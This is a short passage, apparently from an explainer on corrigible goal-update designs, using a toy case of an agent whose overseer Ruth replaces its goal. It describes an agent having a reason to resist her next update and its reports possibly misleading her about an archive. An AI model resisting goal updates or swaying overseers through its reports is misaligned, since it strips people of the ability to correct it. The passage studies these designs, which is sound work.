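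After the update, the agent serves the new goal alone. If Ruth wrote an ordinary goal about plants and didn't transform it, the agent now has a reason to resist her next update. The new goal also reflects what she wants after months of reading the agent's reports. Designs that take a goal from an imagined world try to exclude that influence, but Hudson's design does not. If the reports wrongly convinced her that the archive was worthless, the agent will still follow her new instruction to water the plants.
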